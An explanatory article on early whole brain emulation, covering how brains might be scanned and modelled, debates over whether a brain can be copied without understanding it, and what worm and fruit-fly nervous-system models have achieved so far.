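# Early brain emulations: whole copies, partial copies, and whether minds could be recombined

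## What is a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their interactions closely enough to behave as the brain would. A whole brain emulation covers an entire brain. None exists for humans. Science fiction writers have long called the idea "uploading". In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out its standard technical form, which is to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a suitable computer.

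Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the report project, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, but says it could easily slip by 20 to 50 years.

What such a model would copy is less settled than the phrase "whole brain" suggests. It might be a particular person, memories included, a generic human brain, or only a few working parts of one. A second question is whether anyone could take the copies apart and combine their pieces or memories into new minds. Software is cheap to duplicate, so a copied mind could become a workforce, a prospect the economist Robin Hanson has written about since 1994. A third question is whether the society he and others describe would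 look the same if minds could be partial or recombined.

### Neurons, synapses and update rules

Brains work mainly through neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send their own. In most animals the outgoing signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Some synapses are much stronger than others. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

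A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. The largest finished one covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The fly's brain alone has about 140,000 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. A mouse has about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. The brains differ even more in volume, from 0.04 cubic millimetres for the fly to more than a million for a human. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

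A connectome maps the connections between neurons but contains little information about the signals they carry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but almost none of its chemistry. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann raised this concern in 2013, and that fly connectome data still do not record whether a given connection excites or inhibits, so modellers have to get that information from other sources.

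A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment, and brains change as they run. Update rules are the processes by which activity alters synapses and neurons, and so produces learning and memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, sorts the changes by speed. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over seconds, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, synapses form and disappear, which redraws the wiring itself. The slower the change, the more molecular machinery it involves and the less anyone knows about it. (Sandberg and Bostrom use "update rules" more broadly, for everything that moves a brain from one state to the next. The narrower sense is more useful here, because the fast part and the slow part may not arrive together.)

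### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them.

They give a formal version, in which the brain has a state *x* that changes at each time step according to a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). A function *g* turns the state into output, so that *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). The model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each model state is matched to a brain state. A model that works differently inside is therefore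 not an emulation, even if *G* is chosen to make its outputs match.

Taken literally, this standard is too strict, as they acknowledge. Two copies of a chaotic system drift apart if their starting states differ even slightly, and as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. The looser standard they propose is that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then do something the original might well have done, but not exactly what the original does next.

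Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. Lifelike movement can mislead in the same way. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to link a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, and got highly realistic fly walking.

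To count as an emulation by the website's minimum standard, a model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a simple spiking unit, and run at the speed of spikes. "Nearly all" means 90% of neurons in the report and 95% on the website. The website's minimum does not include learning, but Schons, writing for himself, requires it, along with hormones and certain non-neuronal cells. Without learning, a model could meet the website's minimum and still be unable to remember anything that happened to it.

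### Scan, model, run

The standard method starts with a dead brain. Technicians chemically fix the tissue to preserve its fine structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and participants in the Oxford workshop thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can pick out synapses, and also lets researchers label particular proteins. Both methods destroy the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule could not go back and record it.

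The second step turns images into a model. Software aligns the pictures, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. People then correct the mistakes. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, although recent software is sharply reducing the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the images of one human brain at about 10²¹ bytes and the wiring information they contain at a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less.

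The result is still only a diagram. Each model neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing, and the images don't determine many of these numbers. Modellers therefore tune them until the model neurons fire as real ones do, which requires recordings from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording as a separate stage before the scan. This stage is a weak point because no method has yet captured single spikes from 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and in people researchers can record only from tiny regions during clinical treatment.

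Last, the model has to run, and it needs a body to control and surroundings to sense. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body and surroundings to be the easy part. They estimate that simulating a body with some 600 muscles would take around 10¹⁴ operations per second, and surroundings convincing to every sense several times that, both far less than the brain itself would need. Something like a video game world would be enough for testing. A more convincing one might matter for an emulated person's long-term well-being, because a crude environment could feel confining. Even in a convincing environment, the person might have to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

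### Levels of detail

How fine does the copy have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a ladder of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. Level 1 represents the mind as abstract functions, much as early AI programs did, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions between molecules. Moving down the ladder replaces one difficulty with another. The physics of molecules is well understood, so the lower levels demand less insight into what brain regions do, but they demand far more data and computing power. These are the 2008 estimates for a human brain running at normal speed, for six of the levels:

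| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
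| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | The position and motion of single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |

Level 5 needs about the same memory as level 4 but ten thousand times the processing. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale model would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is slightly less processing than level 4. They regard memory and the links between processors as tighter limits than processing speed.

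All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the behaviour of the larger parts stops depending on the details beneath them. Computers have this property because their logic does not depend on the exact current in each transistor, so one machine can emulate another without copying its electronics. Turbulent fluids lack it. Nobody has settled whether brains have it, and if they don't, emulation fails. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, while two thought that some elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4, and others said level 5. If they are right, a coarser model might be recognisably human without reproducing any particular person.

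### Two kinds of understanding

Component understanding means knowing how each type of neuron and synapse turns inputs into outputs and changes over time. Functional understanding means knowing what larger circuits compute and how they produce perception, thought and action.

A person can copy a mechanical clock if she knows how a spring pushes and how one gear turns another, measures every part, and assembles the same parts in the same arrangement. Her copy will keep time even if she never works out that the escapement releases the spring's energy at equal intervals. She has component understanding of the clock but very little functional understanding, so if her copy runs slow, she will struggle to tell which of her small errors caused the problem.

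Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation needs a great deal of the first kind and only some of the second. Other researchers dispute this.

### What the first emulations might be

A project that stopped short of copying a whole person could stop in several different places.

| Kind | What it copies | What it lacks | What its builders would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-specific | One individual's brain, with that person's memories, skills and character | Ideally, nothing that makes the person who they are | A detailed scan of that individual, and working update rules |
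| Generic | Behaviour and learning typical of the species | Any individual's memories and character | Data pooled from many brains |
| Frozen | The brain's activity from moment to moment | Learning and new memories | The wiring and the fast responses of neurons, but no update rules |
| Partial | Some regions or mechanisms, such as the retina | The rest of the brain | A model of that part, and a substitute for the signals it normally receives |

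Sandberg and Bostrom say that a person-specific emulation's activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that the emulation should keep most of the original's memories and skills. An emulation of a particular animal should be recognisable to somebody who knew the animal. They say a generic human emulation should show the full range of typical human behaviour and have a full capacity to learn. Schons expects generic emulations to come first, because teams will have to combine data from many individuals to get enough.

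The kinds of emulation can overlap, since they describe whose brain the model copies, how much of that brain it copies, and whether the model can learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* interprets Schons's forecast as describing a model both generic and frozen, although Schons lists learning among the requirements. By the memo's estimate, a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

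"Partial" is the loosest of the four terms. Sandberg and Bostrom use it only for a complete neural system, such as a retina or a circuit of the visual cortex, built from a scan of an actual brain. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* applies it to anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

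## Can a brain be copied without understanding how it works?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that what a brain does as a whole follows from its parts and how they interact, so an accurate copy of the parts should do the same. For example, according to one theory, brains bind separate pieces of information into a single concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If this is true, a model with the right neurons and connections would produce the rhythm even if its builders had never heard of the theory.

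The reasoning goes like this:

1. A brain is a signal processor. It turns signals from the senses and the body into signals to muscles and glands.
2. Only a small part of what happens physically inside a brain cell affects those signals.
3. Researchers can identify that small part and model it for each type of cell, without knowing what the larger circuits are for.
4. A model that joins enough of these cells in the right pattern will therefore do what the brain does, even if nobody can explain why.

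Most of the dispute is about whether the signals really depend on so little.

### Why most of the physics might not matter

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson defends the idea that a brain can be copied without understanding how it works. He defines a signal processor as a system designed to keep some intended relation between its inputs and outputs. Every known signal processor has vastly more degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its physical state can vary) than its signals use. A telephone, for example, contains trillions of trillions of jostling atoms. If the jostling could alter a call, the phone would be useless, so engineers design the parts to keep the signal separate from everything else, which Hanson calls decoupling. He expects that evolution has decoupled brains too, because it selected them to perform particular functions.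 He allows that some processors use random inputs, but almost any source of randomness will do for them.

In the earlier notation for emulation, the brain's full state *x* would contain a much smaller set of signal variables *s*. The next value of *s* would depend almost entirely on the current *s* and the inputs *I*. The rest of *x* would add only a little noise, so a modeller could leave it out. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation, with an added reason to expect it in brains.

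Hanson's evidence is that brains are hard to disrupt. They still work nearly as well after a knock on the side of the head or when odd chemicals flood them. Some of those chemicals are drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, yet people on moderate doses can still do most of what most jobs require. He also points to the 200,000 people who had artificial ears when he wrote. Their implants don't simulate the physics of a real ear in detail or reproduce its signals exactly, but they serve most of the same purposes. He applies a similar standard to brains. He wants to show that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thinks the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be plenty for that.

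The drug evidence supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. A drugged brain still has all its molecular machinery, which keeps adjusting to the disturbance, whereas an emulation would lack whatever its builders had left out. So the evidence shows that brains tolerate moderate changes in their chemistry, but not that a model can work without the chemistry.

The artificial ear has a different weakness as evidence. Its designers knew what an ear is for, and a living brain learns to make sense of its imperfect signal. Neither is true of most of the cortex. One reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that thinking is signal processing in Hanson's sense at all, since an ear keeps a fixed relation between sound and nerve signal, while thinking has to find whatever output suits the surroundings. That objection is weaker for single cells, and Hanson only needs to claim that single cells process signals.

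### Brains have no specification

Hanson wrote the post in reply to Timothy Lee, a technology writer who had heard him describe emulation on a podcast. Lee argues in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that computers can emulate one another because people built them to a specification of which details matter. Nobody wrote one for the brain, so Lee thinks modellers have to judge what to keep and will always leave out something that affects the result. He expects the small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

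Hanson replies that natural selection has done the designer's work. Weather was never selected to process signals, so there is no reason to expect its large-scale behaviour to be independent of small details. Lee answered that Hanson had changed his claim. On the podcast he had talked of scanning a brain and running the scan without knowing in any detail how brains work, and now he wanted researchers to find the brain's key signals first, which takes quite a lot of knowledge. Lee also doubted that good knowledge of the parts would be enough. Biologists knew a great deal about proteins and still could not compute how a protein folds. (This example has aged. AI systems such as AlphaFold now predict most proteins' shapes well, though they learn from known shapes instead of calculating the folding atom by atom.)

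Hanson's final position was that emulation requires decent models of how each cell type processes signals, but no further understanding. He thought a simple description of each type should be available because brain cells, unlike folding proteins, exist to process signals. Researchers already had good models of some cell types and needed to model the rest.

Lee is right that this requires knowledge, but it is knowledge of how the components work, which Sandberg and Bostrom also require. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, says that knowledge of cells' electrical properties and gene activity has grown by orders of magnitude over two decades. But many of the adjustable numbers differ between cells of the same type, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that passively recording a brain's activity is often not enough to determine them.

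Lee's point about snowballing errors is weaker. Several of his readers objected that some errors stay small and that prediction is the wrong goal. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next month, but it can produce a realistic climate. Similarly, under the looser standard, a brain emulation only needs to produce realistic overall patterns of activity. It would still fail if its errors consistently leaned in one direction. A climate model with such a bias can settle into the wrong climate, and a biased brain emulation might settle into a seizure or no activity at all.

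### Does the model have to go down to molecules?

The physicist Richard Jones objects more specifically that the basic unit of information processing in a brain is the molecule. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, he compares the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors match atom for atom. Engineers can still predict the output of any of them because they designed the circuit elements with sharp thresholds, so that many slightly different arrangements of atoms produce the same 0 or 1. Jones sees no reason to expect such a clean digital layer in a brain, which nobody designed. Brain activity also keeps changing the brain's physical structure.

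He supports this by describing how neurons signal. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, are proteins that change shape when the voltage changes. Other proteins change shape to release neurotransmitter, and still others change shape when they detect it on the receiving side. Chains of other proteins then strengthen or weaken the synapse. Dennis Bray pointed out in 1995 that a single protein can act as a logic gate, because a small molecule that binds to it can switch its chemical activity on or off. Amoebas use this kind of chemistry to find food and avoid poisons, and neurons inherited it.

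A modeller could replace the chemistry with simpler equations for each synapse. But the numbers in those equations vary between synapses and change as the brain works, so a modeller without molecular knowledge would have to measure them one synapse at a time. Jones concludes that a true simulation must be molecular, which puts it beyond any foreseeable computer.

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson responds that the same argument would apply to bones, muscles and lungs. They are also made of responsive molecules, yet engineers have built working replacements for several organs without modelling them at that scale. He also argues that evolution does have a use for clean layers. Bodies have one main type of muscle for many kinds of movement, one main blood system for moving nearly everything, and one main fast signalling system. Programmable chips called FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays)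 already allow activity to rewire hardware, and random molecular motion is easy to imitate with random numbers. Most people who expect emulation to work already assume that a scan must record a good deal of chemistry.

FPGAs are an awkward example for him. As a commenter on Hanson's blog noted, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on one, and the result depended on stray electrical effects that a human designer would have tried to suppress. The evolved circuit did not use the chip's digital layer, so selection does not guarantee decoupling. Selection for decoupling is probably stronger in brains, which have to keep working despite fevers, injuries and differences between bodies.

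Jones establishes that molecules carry out the brain's work, but a model may not have to track each one. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that models that divide a neuron into compartments and track the currents in each already predict very well when it will fire. Each current is a sum over many channels, so any one channel hardly matters. Averaging is less safe for learning. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some processes in synapses and gene regulation involve so few molecules that a single chance event can change the outcome. Random numbers might substitute for these events too, but the modeller would need to know which events to randomise and how often they occur.

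Jones and Hanson also have different standards for success. Jones counts a mind as uploaded only if the simulation accurately predicts what that individual will do and convinces observers that it has captured who the person is. Hanson wants a competent worker, and a model could easily be one without meeting Jones's standard.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a copy needs more than the connectome to have a mind. The main evidence is neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which help to predict aggression, don't appear in a wiring diagram either. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably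 without changing a single connection.

Hanson cites drugs to show how much disturbance a brain can tolerate, while Mandelbaum uses them as evidence of how much brain chemistry matters. Both can be right, since a sedated accountant can still add even though the drug has changed her state of mind. An emulation would therefore have to represent neuromodulators and hormones, at least as levels that rise and fall and change how neurons respond.

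This is a serious problem for anyone who planned to run a bare connectome. It is less of one for Sandberg and Bostrom, who never proposed to. They rate it very likely that an emulation will need neurotransmitters and neuromodulators that nobody has yet discovered, but expect only minor difficulty in adding them to a model, because they should resemble the known ones. They think it somewhat likely that the model will also need the body's chemical environment, which would be harder. (They may be too relaxed about this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit neuromodulation, and that tracking neuromodulators across a brain is harder than recording its electrical activity.)

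Mandelbaum thinks defenders of emulation must choose between two unattractive positions. They can say that the mind depends on functions carried out below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Builders would then need much more data and knowledge, and emulation's main attraction was the promise of avoiding that need. Or they can accept what he calls the biological theory of consciousness, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, which holds that experience depends on the particular biological machinery of brains, so a software copy would feel nothing.

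Block bases his case for the biological theory partly on experiments in which people glimpse a grid of twelve letters. They can report only three or four letters from the whole grid, yet they can report just as many from any single row the experimenter picks out afterwards. Block infers that they experience all twelve letters but can access only a few, so experience cannot simply be the availability of information for report. Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true, only that it remains one of the few live options.

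He then argues that a copy without feelings might be useless as well as unconscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads that feel nothing may want nothing, and in that case even a billion clever uploads would do no work. They may not even have beliefs, if part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action.

This doesn't follow if the model reproduces the brain's causes and effects. If the emulated neurons fire as the originals would have, including those that drive the hands and voice, the emulation will do its job and say that it wants to, whether or not it feels anything. The biological theory is about which systems have experiences, and it gives no reason to expect the neurons to fire differently. Mandelbaum's worry about motivation is much stronger if the builders have left out chemistry that drives motivation, and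 in that case the emulation's behaviour would reveal the omission.

### Which kind of emulation would come first?

It might be possible to copy a brain without understanding much about how it works, but the first copy might still rely heavily on such understanding. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists as an open research question whether the first working emulation will copy low-level detail with little grasp of what the brain computes, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe, make heavy use of advanced cognitive neuroscience, or be something else.

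The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in the Oxford workshop, expects brain emulation to rely heavily on cognitive neuroscience. In *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (Muehlhauser 2014), he accepts that the low-level route is technically possible but seriously doubts that emulation will happen that way. In his analogy, a philosopher before aeroplanes could prove that flight was possible by pointing out that a machine might copy every flap of a bird's wings, but the Wright brothers needed to know about lift, drag and thrust. Hayworth thinks neuroscientists will understand the brain deeply at every level well before anyone can scan a whole human brain.

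Hayworth gives a deliberately provocative example. Certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex seem to limit how many of the main excitatory cells are active at once. He doubts that an emulation will model these neurons in any detail, since a programmer could impose the limit directly. That would be reckless today because the neurons may have other functions. He says researchers will know which shortcuts are safe by the time a human emulation is feasible, and that the experiments to find out are much simpler than emulation itself.

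For the higher levels, Hayworth starts from ACT-R, a framework that models human thought as if-then rules acting on stored facts, with each rule taking about 50 milliseconds. Researchers have used it to predict people's errors and reaction times, and in one case the timing and strength of activity in brain scans. Muehlhauser noted that two standard neuroscience reference works, nearly 3,000 pages between them, don't appear to mention it. Hayworth agreed that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of ACT-R, and called this a tragedy. He said that explaining the mind from neurons alone would be like explaining Microsoft Word from transistors.

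Hayworth's comparison with Word works against him, because people can copy Word and run the copy without being able to explain it transistor by transistor. His claim is really a forecast about whether the understanding or the scans will arrive first, and developments since 2014 are mixed. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever-larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in those brains stay sparse, so researchers may map wiring faster than they can work out what it does. But some of the most promising recent models rely on knowledge of function. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete describes early successes that combined a connectome with what researchers already knew about a circuit to infer what its neurons do. She says the challenge is to repeat this across a whole brain, where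 nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

A brain emulation would most likely use shortcuts for the circuits that researchers understand and copy everything else in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect a mixture, but with more low-level detail than Hayworth expects.

### Choosing the detail, finding the faults, testing the result

Even a purely low-level project would need some functional understanding, starting with the choice of what to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to settle the level of detail by experiment. Researchers would emulate a small piece of nervous system at several levels and find the coarsest one that still performs the original's computations. To judge that, researchers must know what the piece computes. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore favour the retina as an early target, as its function is fairly well understood. They warn that other heavily studied systems,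 such as the hippocampus, may be very hard to work with because their inputs, outputs and functions are poorly characterised.

Choosing a level of detail involves hundreds of smaller choices. Linssen and Koene point out that a neuron model can have thousands of compartments or a handful, and that accuracy declines gradually as the number falls, with no established rule for where to stop. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing. Storing a synapse's strength in 8 bits instead of 64 saves a great deal of memory across a whole brain but loses some precision. Linssen and Koene also warn that details too minor to notice individually could matter a lot together. They cite genetic studies that have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect.

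More data can make up for less understanding, up to a point. As another commenter on Overcoming Bias put it, how much you can discard depends on how much you understand. A team that didn't know which details mattered could try to record all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend roughly this for worms, fish larvae and flies, so that researchers can then find out which details a model needs. Doing the same for a human brain would be enormously expensive.

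Understanding matters even more once something goes wrong. Suppose a finished emulation never wakes up. The software may have missed some synapses, the model of one cell type may be wrong, or the builders may have omitted a neuromodulator that keeps brains awake. They can't compare the billions of model neurons with the originals, because nobody recorded most of the originals. But somebody who knows which circuits control waking can check those first. For each region, the builders need to know which signals it receives, what its healthy activity looks like, and what happens to a person or an animal when it fails. They don't need to know how that activity amounts to a thought.

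Testing the finished emulation takes less theory, because behaviour can be checked directly. Linssen and Koene want to run a broad set of skill tests on the emulation and compare the results with those of the original person or of typical brains. There are no agreed tests yet, and Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Linssen and Koene also note that some omissions would be very hard to detect in behaviour without a test aimed at them. Hanson's employer has the easiest task, since she can give the emulation a week's work and see whether it gets done, though she will need a neuroscientist to diagnose any failure.

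## What have the animal emulations built so far copied?

Every model of an animal's nervous system so far combines wiring copied from real brains with parameter values that its builders fitted, guessed or borrowed from other species. Good behaviour in such a model supports the idea that a brain can be copied without being understood, but only if the behaviour comes from the copied wiring, and often it doesn't.

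### The worm: forty years with a wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They combined images of five worms into one map, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Ordinary computers have been able to run a model of this size for years, but no faithful virtual worm exists, which suggests that a wiring diagram and standard equations for neurons are not enough to build one.

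The longest-running attempt is OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe a modular engine that lets other researchers add data or change one part of the model to test an idea. A later overview with the same main title describes how the project joined c302, its model of the neurons, to Sibernetic, a model of the worm's body moving through a fluid or gel. The model's wiring came from the worm's connectome. Researchers had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers inferred the rest from similar channels in other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm's movements have no effect on its brain. It can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, seek out a comfortable temperature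 or learn.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does feed sensations back to the brain. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each split into many small compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its builders checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings and derived the settings for the others by sorting them into functional groups. They had no measurements for most of the synapses, so they used software to adjust these until the model neurons' activity rose and fell together in the same pattern as in living worms. The close match with that pattern is therefore a result of fitting, and doesn't show that the wiring produces the right activity by itself. Removing the connections disrupts the model's activity and its crawling, but the same would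 be true of almost any network.

A connectome omits much of what these modellers needed. Most worm neurons signal with graded voltages rather than spikes, and the size of each signal depends on channels that nobody has measured in most of the cells. The worm also relies heavily on neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that can travel beyond the synapse and act on other cells. Its genes encode more than 300 of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any.

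In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts signals between its neurons. Using optogenetics, they activated neurons one at a time with light in genetically altered worms and recorded which other neurons responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted because some of them passed outside the synapses, so even a model based on a perfect connectome would have got these wrong.

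Recordings that could fill the gaps are scarce, partly because the worm's brain bends as it crawls, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each at 1.7 images a second. Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose artificial neural networks, with no built-in biology, on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

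Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the worm needed its own equivalent of the Allen Institute because no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm to work out how each one turns inputs into outputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. This would provide the component understanding that the worm modellers have lacked. The worm is therefore strong evidence against emulation from a connectome alone, but much weaker evidence against the fuller kind of copy that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, because nobody has collected the data to try one.

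### A fly brain with one adjustable number

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet the best-known model of it is far simpler than BAAIWorm. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female's brain. That is about 91% of the brain's neurons, enough to count as a whole brain in the 2025 report but not on its website.

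Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It adds up its inputs, steadily loses charge, and fires a spike if its voltage gets high enough. Two equations describe it between spikes:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *V*₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The drive from other neurons, *g*, pushes the voltage away from rest, and the leak pulls it back. *T*, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds. *τ*, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the drive fades. An experiment on the model goes like this:

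1. The experimenter makes some chosen neurons fire, such as those that taste sugar.
2. When a neuron fires, the drive on each neuron it connects to changes by an amount *w*, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds.
3. Any neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires in turn, drops back to −52, and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.
4. The experimenter counts how often each neuron fires in one simulated second, and averages over 30 runs.

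The model represents the wiring with *w* = *s* × *n* × *W*. The connectome gives *n*, the number of synapses from one neuron to the other. The sign *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. *W* is the effect of a single synapse, which the model sets to 0.275 millivolts for every synapse. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

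Shiu and colleagues used another group's software to decide whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. The software predicts the transmitter at each synapse from electron microscope images. They classed a neuron as inhibitory if the software predicted GABA or glutamate at more than half of its output sites, and as excitatory otherwise. Treating glutamate as inhibitory was uncertain, because in flies it can also excite neurons. When they treated it as excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and the rate of false alarms in one of their tests rose from 1% to 16%.

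Nearly everything else came from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons, which left *W* as the only number to fit. The researchers chose *W* so that sugar-tasting neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart.

This calibration guarantees that sugar activates MN9 in the model, so the other results matter more. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations in which Shiu and colleagues shuffled them at random. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9.

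The model also predicted that some taste neurons, which respond to low salt among other things, suppress feeding unless the sugar is strong. This was unexpected, because researchers had thought that these neurons signal an attractive taste. Shiu and colleagues then activated the same neurons with light in living flies and saw the same pattern.

Grooming was a harder test because the researchers had set *W* using a different circuit. They activated 147 touch-sensing neurons in the model's antennae, and the activity converged on the few neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Two groups of these touch sensors connect to one of the key neurons, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone are too close to predict so large a difference.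 In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet checked this in a fly.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of this model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The 95% accuracy that people often quote matches one part of that total, a screen of 106 types of neuron from the fly's main feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of the types would extend the proboscis when activated, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. So it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%.

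Even this 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no effect" on the proboscis for all 106 types would have scored 87%. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with one false alarm. Its predictions outside the screen were 84% accurate. (The paper's robustness checks also report a 95%, but that is how often a version with stronger synapses agreed with the standard version.) All these figures concern feeding and grooming, and none measures how closely the model reproduces the brain as a whole.

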